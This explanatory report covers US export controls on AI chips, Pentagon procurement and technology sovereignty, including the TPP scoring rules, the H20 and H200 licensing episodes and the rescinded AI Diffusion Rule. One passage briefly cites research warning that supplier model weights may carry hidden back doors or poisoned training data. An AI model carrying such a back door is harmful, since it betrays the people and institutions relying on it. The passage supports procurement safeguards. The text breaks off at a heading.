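# Export controls, defence procurement and technology sovereignty: how they bind frontier AI firms to governments

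## What AI firms and governments need from each other

Frontier AI firms train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Governments influence them in three main ways. Export controls forbid firms to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or persons, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Defence procurement makes the state a customer, sometimes a demanding one. Technology sovereignty policies aim to keep AI capacity where no other state can cut it off. American law matters most because most of the firms, and the main designers of the chips they train on, are in the United States.

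Governments mostly do not train frontier models themselves, so they have to get them from companies. The companies in turn need several things that a state can grant or refuse.

### What a firm depends on

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished product. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few companies design these chips (Nvidia is the largest), and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, so their supply is easier to police than that of most goods. The United States can police it even when the chips are made in Taiwan, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly everything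 inside the United States and nearly everything of American origin wherever it is. They also cover foreign goods if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value (usually 10 or 25 per cent, depending on the destination), and some foreign goods with no American parts if they were made using listed American technology, software or equipment.

Chips need buildings and electricity. In the United States, states, counties and utilities handle most of the permits and grid connections, so the federal government has less control over a domestic data centre than over the chips inside it. If a firm builds abroad because it cannot get enough power at home, the federal government gains more control, since exporting the chips may require a licence.

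Firms also need people and customers. Many AI researchers work outside their country of citizenship, so they need visas, and American rules restrict what some of them may see at work. Revenue from foreign customers helps pay for the next round of training, but the firm's home government can forbid the sale and the customer's government can forbid the purchase.

No state can easily withhold published research, published software or open-weight models. Published software generally falls outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

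### What states want

Denying capability to rivals has a long legal history. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces comprehensive peacetime controls to the Export Control Act of 1949, in which Congress justified them as a way to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. The chip controls that BIS issued in October 2022 rest on national security. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, they were meant to counter China's acquisition of chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its armed forces.

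If a buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere, an export control achieves little and the exporter loses the sale. Fergusson and colleagues note that since 1969 Congress has told the government to consider foreign availability when it decides whether to control a good. Much of the dispute over AI controls is about how good the alternatives are, with the added worry that controls may speed their development.

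States also want to use AI themselves to sort intelligence, plan operations and write software, so they need firms willing to sell it to them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) used surveys and interviews to examine how commercial AI firms regard the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) as a customer. Most firms found the decision to contract with it complex. They cared about how long an award takes, what happens to their intellectual property, and whether the contract allows for the way AI is developed. They often cited the complexity of the process as a reason to stay away. The study predates the disputes of 2026, so it doesn't cover the newer worry that a supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon may lose more than the contract.

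Governments also need assurance of supply. A state that relies on a model wants to know that nobody can switch it off, price it out of reach or change it at a bad moment. Most countries worry that a foreign government could do this, but in the United States, where the leading suppliers are domestic, the worry can be about the supplier itself.

Each lever offers the firm something and takes something in return.

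| Lever | Legal instrument | What it gives the firm | What it costs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | In the US, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the EAR and BIS licences | Permitted access to foreign markets; rivals in restricted countries get less computing power | Lost sales, delay, checks on customers and foreign staff |
| Defence procurement | Contracts and prototype agreements; statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier; the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can make firms accept and prioritise defence orders | Revenue, access to classified work, standing with other public buyers | Compliance work, pressure on the firm's own limits on use, the risk of exclusion or compulsion |
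| Technology-sovereignty policy | Subsidies, public contracts, rules on where data sits and who may own suppliers | Funding, sites and power, a protected home market | Conditions on ownership, location and control; closed doors in other countries |

The first row does not show that interests differ within the industry. Export controls reduce a chip designer's sales but may help a firm that trains models in the United States by leaving its foreign rivals short of chips.

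### The basic terms

An export licence is official permission for a particular transfer. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion arm, says 95 per cent of products require no licence. Even an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) may not need one, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A wilful violation carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to Fergusson and colleagues.

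If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the EAR treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. The rule depends on the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and it exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status such as refugees, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 applications for deemed-export licences, about 4 per cent of its total, and about 44 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals. These figures predate the boom in large AI models, but they show why a laboratory with an international staff has to pay attention to export controls even if it ships nothing abroad.

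Whoever holds a model's weights can run, copy and retrain the model without the developer, whereas a customer who uses it through an interface sends text to servers whose operator can refuse a request or close the account. Export law has drawn a similar distinction between receiving something and using it remotely. In January 2025 BIS created a control on the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS later declined to enforce the rule and then moved to rescind it. BIS also long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the interim rule that BIS issued in November 2026 as a significant exception to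 that advice. The government had already invoked export powers over models themselves in June 2026, when it issued an order on two of Anthropic's models.

A usage policy is a firm's set of rules for what customers may do with its models, published or written into a contract. The firm can enforce it by monitoring traffic and closing accounts, by suing, or by training the model to refuse prohibited requests.

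Supply-chain risk ordinarily means the danger that someone will tamper with a product or disrupt it before or after it enters a buyer's systems. A standard example is a hostile state hiding a back door in a network router. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and those of its contractors. In 2026 the Pentagon applied this designation to Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its models.

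Technology sovereignty means a state's ability to obtain, run and govern critical technology without another state being able to cut it off or dictate its use. It is a matter of degree. If a country runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in its own data centre, no one can recall the model, but the next generation of chips may depend on a licence from Washington. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) applies a similar idea inside the armed forces. It defines "decision sovereignty" as the state's authority over six parts of an AI-supported decision: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. By this definition, a state can lack decision sovereignty even if a human officer approves every action, because a supplier may have already decided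 which options the officer sees.

### Who decides in Washington

The US Bureau of Industry and Security writes the Export Administration Regulations, grants or denies licences and enforces the rules. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the dispute can go through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries and then to the president. The departments have 90 days in all to settle an application or refer it to the president, who has no deadline.

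The Pentagon therefore takes part in export licensing and has its own budget for buying AI. It can choose its suppliers and bargain over terms. Anthropic, its main opponent in court, accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may pick its contractors and manage them through the usual procedures. Those procedures include stop-work orders, contract changes, termination, and suspension or debarment from future contracts. Designating a company a supply-chain risk is a rarer step, and a harsher one because it also binds other companies in their work for the Pentagon.

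The White House directs both departments. Congress has delegated its power over exports to the president in broad terms, and presidents have stretched their authority. When the main export statute lapsed, they used emergency powers to keep the controls running for most of the years from 1994 to 2018. The agency that issues a rule does not always write it. WilmerHale points out that BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written and directed the November 2026 rule.

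Courts can set aside an unlawful decision, but they cannot pick a supplier or write a contract, so a firm that wins in court may restore its reputation and still not get the contract. Courts have less power to review export controls, since the 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's work from the general law on judicial review of agencies. They have more power over procurement but use it cautiously. In April 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend Anthropic's designation. One reason it gave was its reluctance to take on "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets AI during a war, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

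### How AI differs from ordinary arms supply

A state that buys artillery shells owns them outright, and they work after delivery much as they did at the acceptance test. Makers of modern aircraft keep some control after the sale through spare parts and software support. AI suppliers keep more, because their control extends to which orders the product will carry out.

After a model has learned from a huge body of text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, which shapes which requests it fulfils and which it refuses. The refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's skills, so they can't simply be switched off, although the separate filters that firms also put around a model are easy to remove. A buyer who holds the weights can try to retrain the model, at some cost and some risk to its abilities, while a buyer who only has an interface can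 retrain it only as far as the supplier permits.

A supplier's control over its model after the sale depends largely on where the model runs. A supplier that hosts the model itself can block a user or quickly swap in a new version, but it may have no access to a model inside a closed government network. The D.C. Circuit ordered the parties to address whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them or their updates. Anthropic answered that it loses access once the military deploys its Claude model and that it has no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The majority that ruled for the Pentagon in September looked instead at the model's design, finding that "the company encodes restrictions into Claude" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

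These claims are compatible as descriptions of the technology. A supplier can lack control over the running system and still have determined much of its behaviour before delivery, and it can influence that behaviour again through each update the buyer accepts. Refusing an update does not fully free the buyer from the supplier, because the buyer is left with an ageing model while rivals move to newer ones.

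A military buyer can establish whether an artillery shell is reliable by inspecting it, but inspection establishes much less about an AI model. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), which compares AI with conventional software from the military buyer's perspective, explains why. A model's outputs are probabilistic and vary with the data, so no test programme covers every case, and engineers can only partly interpret many of its components. Weights from an outside supplier may also bring a hidden back door or the effects of poisoned training data into a deployed system. The paper calls for a bill of materials that records a model's datasets and training settings, which would help to trace a fault but could not prove that there is none. It is therefore hard for a buyer to check a supplier it distrusts, and for an honest supplier to show that it can be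 trusted.

Wei and Shu add that suppliers also gain influence through the threat of withdrawal and through habit, as officers and procurement staff adjust their expectations to what one company's model will do. None of this requires bad intent. They propose treating models as replaceable parts of a system that the state owns, with the state controlling the routing, the logs and the final approval. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test such a system. It also depends heavily on substitutes being available. A defence ministry can build an interface that accepts any model and still find that only a handful of firms make one good enough, and that some of them have much the same usage policy.

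## Export controls on AI chips and what they have achieved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the military case for the American controls on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It reasoned that developers use advanced chips to train advanced AI models, which can help design weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems. It also reasoned that China wants these models so that its armed forces can surpass those of the United States and its allies. BIS said that it did not want to undercut American technology leadership, which depends partly on selling chips abroad, and this aim has conflicted with the military one ever since.

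### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022 and brought it into force in stages over two weeks. It required licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required "US persons" to get a licence for specific activities that support the making of certain chips in China. A temporary general licence let companies continue some manufacturing in China if the goods were for use elsewhere. BIS took no public comments beforehand, and later explained that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

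The 2022 controls covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of its leading chips that had slower connections but kept almost all of their arithmetic speed. They were legal to sell to China and still good for training AI models.

In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed in the test with two measures of computing power. It also extended the chip controls from China and Macau to about 40 countries, which made it harder to buy the chips through a neighbouring country. By then BIS had received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could follow it, and that everyone else would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by stopping legal exports. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

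### How BIS scores a chip

BIS files each controlled item under an Export Control Classification Number. The number for AI chips is 3A090, and the main measure in it is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' datasheets normally include the doubling, so in practice the score is the datasheet figure multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. If a chip works in several formats, the highest score counts, and if it has several processing units,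 their scores are added together.

A limit on TPP alone would leave an obvious loophole. A designer could split one big processor into several small chips, each under the limit, and the buyer could wire them together. The second measure, performance density, mostly closes this loophole. It is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting only dies that use modern non-planar transistors. A small chip with a modest TPP can therefore still exceed the density limit.

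| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one of these tests. Chips that score under 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt, which excludes most gaming hardware from the controls.

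The H100 was the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists it at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying this by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit format gives the same result because the chip does half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the chip falls under 3A090.a whatever its density.

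Nvidia gives the same 8-bit speed for the H200 as for the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. TPP doesn't account for memory, where the H200 has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80 and can read it at 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* puts its speed at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. That is just under the 2,400 at which the first 3A090.b test begins. Because its TPP is still above 1,600, the H20 must also stay below a performance density limit of 3.2. It uses the same die as the H100, which Wikipedia gives as 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 divided by 814, or about 2.9.

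| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density (approximate) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Result under 3A090 | Caught by 3A090.a | Caught by 3A090.a | Not caught |

The H20 stays under the density limit only because its die is so large. According to Wccftech, 78 of its 144 processor blocks are active. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have needed a licence. The rule therefore favoured shipping a large die with nearly half of its processor blocks switched off.

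The table also shows a weakness in the score. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but reads its memory faster. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in that role. But a chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, which the H20 does well. A control based on TPP therefore restricts training models more than running them, and running them has become a larger part of what AI firms do with their chips.

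### Who needs a licence, and how BIS decides

The exporter applies for the licence, and whether one is needed depends on where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), any shipment of advanced AI chips to about 40 countries needed a licence before November 2026, and the number has since risen to about 45. Suppliers also need a licence to sell these chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another destination under a US arms embargo. An exporter can ship H100s to a German firm's data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, but needs one to ship them to a Chinese firm's Frankfurt subsidiary. A January 2025 rule, which was never enforced, would have required a licence for 3A090.a chips worldwide. BIS rescinded it in the November 2026 rule, which mainly concerns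 computing power in overseas data centres.

An application to export AI chips must include a purchase order and the combined TPP of the whole shipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of approval, under a presumption of denial, or case by case with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a licence unless something is wrong with the application. Few firms apply when they face a presumption of denial, since they can expect a refusal. Since 2023 the presumption of denial has applied to arms-embargoed destinations, Macau and restricted-country companies located elsewhere, while most other destinations that need a licence have had a presumption of approval. Exporters can send some less powerful data-centre chips to certain places under a licence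 exception if they notify BIS first.

These controls depend on the exporter knowing what the chip is. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, and a customer can lie about a design's purpose. Since January 2025 the manufacturer has had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. It can rebut the presumption with, for example, a statement of the chip's scores from a designer that BIS recognises, or proof that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and that a trusted company packaged it. The same version of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, so a Chinese chip designer has trouble getting both the processor and the memory from abroad.

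### The H20 and the 15 per cent deal

The H20 complied with every published threshold, but in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. According to NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*, Nvidia disclosed that the requirement would last indefinitely. The company took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. That quarter, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the restriction took hold and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the firm could not reduce the Hopper design (the generation all three chips belong to) any further to comply.

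The ban lasted a few months, until Huang persuaded President Trump to lift it. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, but the licences were of little use without rules for the payment. According to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August 2025 that Washington had published no regulation codifying the arrangement. Duffy (2025) reported in *Nvidia says it’s missing out on China sales* that Nvidia had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July, although China had accounted for 13 per cent of its revenue the year before. Kress thought sales of $2 billion to $5 billion were possible in the next quarter if the restrictions eased. But by then Beijing opposed the chip on security grounds, and Nvidia had reportedly stopped making it.

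The deal was also legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a payment of 15 per cent of export revenue in return for permission to export looks much like one. Taking a share of the revenue does not reduce any risk to national security from selling a chip to China, and if the sale is harmless, it is hard to see why it needed a licence.

### The H200 and its conditions

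On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent share for the US government. A BIS rule and an import tariff put this into effect in January 2026, according to JD Supra. The government's share was now legally a duty on goods entering the United States.

That worked because the rule required the chips to pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chips sent directly from the factory in Taiwan still faced a presumption of denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, they had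 to go first to the United States, where an independent laboratory tested a sample from each shipment and the customs service collected the 25 per cent.

The H200 fits comfortably under both ceilings, and so does the H100. BIS attached a long list of conditions to the new review:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any order from an American customer or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
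- China's total purchases of a chip, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers since that chip went on sale.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that none of these can use the chips remotely.
- The exporter must describe the physical security at the site and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

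The cap on Nvidia's H200 exports to China becomes more restrictive over time because it is set at half the number shipped to American customers. As those customers move to newer chips, that number stops growing, and so does the cap. The conditions on supply protect American AI firms as much as national security, because those firms compete for output from the same factories.

BIS's rule made it easier to send advanced chips to China than to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. A Chinese company could apply under the new standard for H200s to use in Shanghai, but an application to send the same chip to its data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, even though American officials might find chips there easier to inspect.

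### How many chips arrived

In January 2026 China agreed to import several hundred thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Routing the chips through the United States let Washington collect a duty on them, but Beijing was reportedly worried that chips taking this route might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

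The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips, out of allowances of up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted most of the remainder kept in Hong Kong. Running the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia then held, largely for Chinese customers, would take about 625 megawatts, more than the roughly 581 megawatts that all of Hong Kong's data centres have together.

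Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia did not disclose the H200's share, so the number of chips cannot be calculated from the figure. Several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each by then, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to cross, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

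### Who lobbied for what

Nvidia spent years arguing for access to China, mostly through Huang himself. His commercial case was the size of the Chinese market, which he valued at $50 billion, growing by 50 per cent a year. His public case was about influence. He told analysts that China has roughly half of the world's AI researchers, and that if they build on American chips, American technology becomes the world standard. If they can't, he argued, they will build on something else and export it. "The question is not whether China will have AI, it already does," PC Gamer quotes him as saying.

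Huang's argument has some merit. Programmers write software for a particular family of chips and find it hard to switch, which is one reason Nvidia leads the market. But Huang had a financial interest in the sales, and his argument would justify selling China the newest chips as readily as the old ones. Nvidia did seek permission to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, but the administration never granted it.

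The government chose a policy between a ban and open trade. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer designs might slow China's drive for self-sufficiency without giving up the American lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quotes its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Members of Congress from both parties objected that China was gaining access to chips critical for developing AI.

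The firms that train models do not all share Nvidia's interests. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter controls because it sees computing power as the United States' clearest advantage over China. OpenAI's public proposals in 2025 accepted strict limits on China but put more weight on helping American AI spread elsewhere. Both companies compete with Chinese laboratories and stand to gain from strict controls on China. Anthropic and Nvidia each have a commercial interest in the policy they favour, but that does not make Anthropic's argument or Huang's wrong.

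Nvidia's position shifted in November 2026, when Huang resigned and, a few days later, the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* quotes the new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that the next chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully". The company can afford to be cautious about sales to China. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, gives its data-centre revenue for the quarter as $107.6 billion, so the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China came to just over 2 per cent of that.

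### Whether the controls slow Chinese laboratories

That 2 per cent roughly indicates how little new American computing power reached China by the licensed route. It leaves out chips bought before the rules tightened, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it does not measure China's total computing power. It also reflects the decisions of two governments. The American ban kept legal sales of the newest chips, Blackwell and Rubin, at zero. For the H200 in 2026, Washington had issued the licences but Beijing held up the deliveries, so the American controls were not the immediate cause of any H200 shortage at Chinese laboratories that summer.

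Chip smuggling is hard to measure directly, so investigators rely on indirect evidence, which now includes the weights of AI models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The researchers found numerical patterns that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. US officials and news reports had already claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, were training on Blackwell hardware.

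If the finding holds up, it is better evidence than an anonymous official's claim, because anyone can download the weights and repeat the analysis. But a pattern in the weights shows only the type of chip, not how many were used or where. A laboratory could have trained on smuggled Blackwells in China or on rented ones in a data centre in south-east Asia, and renting was generally lawful until November 2026. The study therefore suggests that the controls did not entirely keep advanced chips out of Chinese developers' reach, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people broke the law. It also can't cover models whose weights are secret.

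Chinese companies behave as if they were short of chips. In January 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, although the H200 was already well behind Nvidia's best chips. Companies with enough good chips at home would have had little reason to want so many. When BIS moved against remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He had an interest in saying so, but he would also have had a reason to play the rule down if he wanted to reassure investors.

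The most specific evidence concerns training. Chinese laboratories increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, but outside observers believe they still train their leading models on Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware cites DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training needs more reliable chips than running a model does, because a fault in one chip can stall all the others. Chinese firms can therefore serve their customers but find it harder to build their next models, which is roughly the effect that controls on computing power should have.

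DeepSeek's earlier success is evidence against this. In January 2025 it released R1, which it claimed could match the best American products at a fraction of the cost, and Nvidia's shares fell steeply. R1 shows that a shortage of computing power does not always produce correspondingly worse models, because engineers with fewer chips put more effort into using them well. But it is weaker evidence that the controls had failed than many people thought, since DeepSeek could have used the same efficient methods to build something better still with more chips.

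The gap between the best American and Chinese models is a poor measure of how well the controls have worked. American firms started ahead and have had more money to spend, and some of the Chinese models may have been trained on chips that the controls were meant to withhold. The gap is an even worse measure of progress towards the controls' stated aim, which was to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces, because a military needs far fewer chips than a company serving hundreds of millions of users and would probably be the last customer in China to run short.

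### China's own chip industry

The most serious objection to the controls is that they may defeat their own purpose over time. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to use inferior domestic ones. Once they can't, Huawei and other Chinese designers gain a captive market, revenue for research, and customers who find the faults in their products. BIS heard this argument early, when a member of Congress commenting on the 2022 rule passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

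Events since then give the objection some support. Chinese firms have stepped up work on their own AI chips since 2022, and Huawei has made real progress with its Ascend 910C, though the chip remains behind Nvidia's products. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) lists a one-gigawatt data centre that the AI developer Zhipu opened without any Nvidia hardware, and a supercomputer, LineShine, that uses no graphics processors. It also cites Chinese chips in delivery vans and driver-assistance systems, but these are weak evidence because such chips are far less capable than those needed to train a frontier model. Zhipu's data centre is stronger evidence, though its size in gigawatts doesn't show how much computing it gets from each unit of power.

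Defenders of the controls can reply that China was going to build its own chip industry in any case, and the H200 episode supports them. If the objection were right, Chinese firms would have returned to Nvidia when Washington reopened the market, and domestic chipmakers would have lost ground. The firms did want to return, but Beijing stopped most of them, partly to protect those chipmakers. Selling China more chips can't slow its drive for self-sufficiency if its government won't let the chips in.

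The episode doesn't settle the matter, because it came after three years of controls. By 2026 the United States had allowed sales of the H20 to China, banned them, allowed them again for a fee and then offered a better chip. Any government would conclude from this that it could not rely on the supplier. China might have been less determined to replace Nvidia if the United States had never restricted sales, but there is no way to test this.

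The other reply is that demand for Chinese chips helps Huawei only if someone can make them in quantity, and the United States also restricts the machines that make advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. So although the chip controls push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, the equipment controls limit what the factories can supply. How long that limit lasts depends on how quickly Chinese firms learn to make the equipment and memory themselves. If they take ten years, the controls will have caused a long delay while AI is changing fast, but if they take three, the United States will have given up a large market and will face a new competitor.

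## Export controls on computing power in overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them abroad. For example, a company in Malaysia imported the chips and sold time on them, and the Chinese customer sent in its data and code over the internet. Under the long-standing advice of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), this did not count as an export to China because the customer never received a chip.

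After the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smuggling probably explains some of those imports, but a company had little reason to smuggle chips into China if it could sell their computing power to customers there, apparently without breaking the law.

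In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag obliges the exporter to ask questions but does not by itself forbid the sale, and an ordinary internet company could often answer those questions well enough.

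### The AI Diffusion Rule

The outgoing Biden administration had tried a much broader solution in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and relaxed it by country. Eighteen places in the top tier, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, would have had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would have had none. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War.

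The rationing applied to the dozens of countries in between, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Each had a cap on the total computing power that companies there could import, measured in total processing performance (TPP). A company could import outside the cap if it met security and access conditions and BIS approved it as a "validated end user". According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, approval allowed a company to import more than six times the amount otherwise allowed for its entire country. Companies without approval would have had to compete for the national quota before it ran out.

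Under one of the rule's licence exceptions, buyers in the top tier had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside that tier. According to Hogan Lovells, such transfers included renting out the chips' computing power. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, BIS had to receive the certificate in advance.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Chip firms and allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime. The administration had no replacement ready. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which of the older controls it had absorbed were still in force. In May 2026 BIS had to issue guidance confirming that one of them, the 2023 licence requirement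 for chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

BIS's interim final rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the tiers, the caps, the special scheme for approved data centres and a control on model weights. BIS kept its authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Without that authority, Washington would have no control over a Taiwanese-made chip in a Malaysian data centre.

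### The licence trigger

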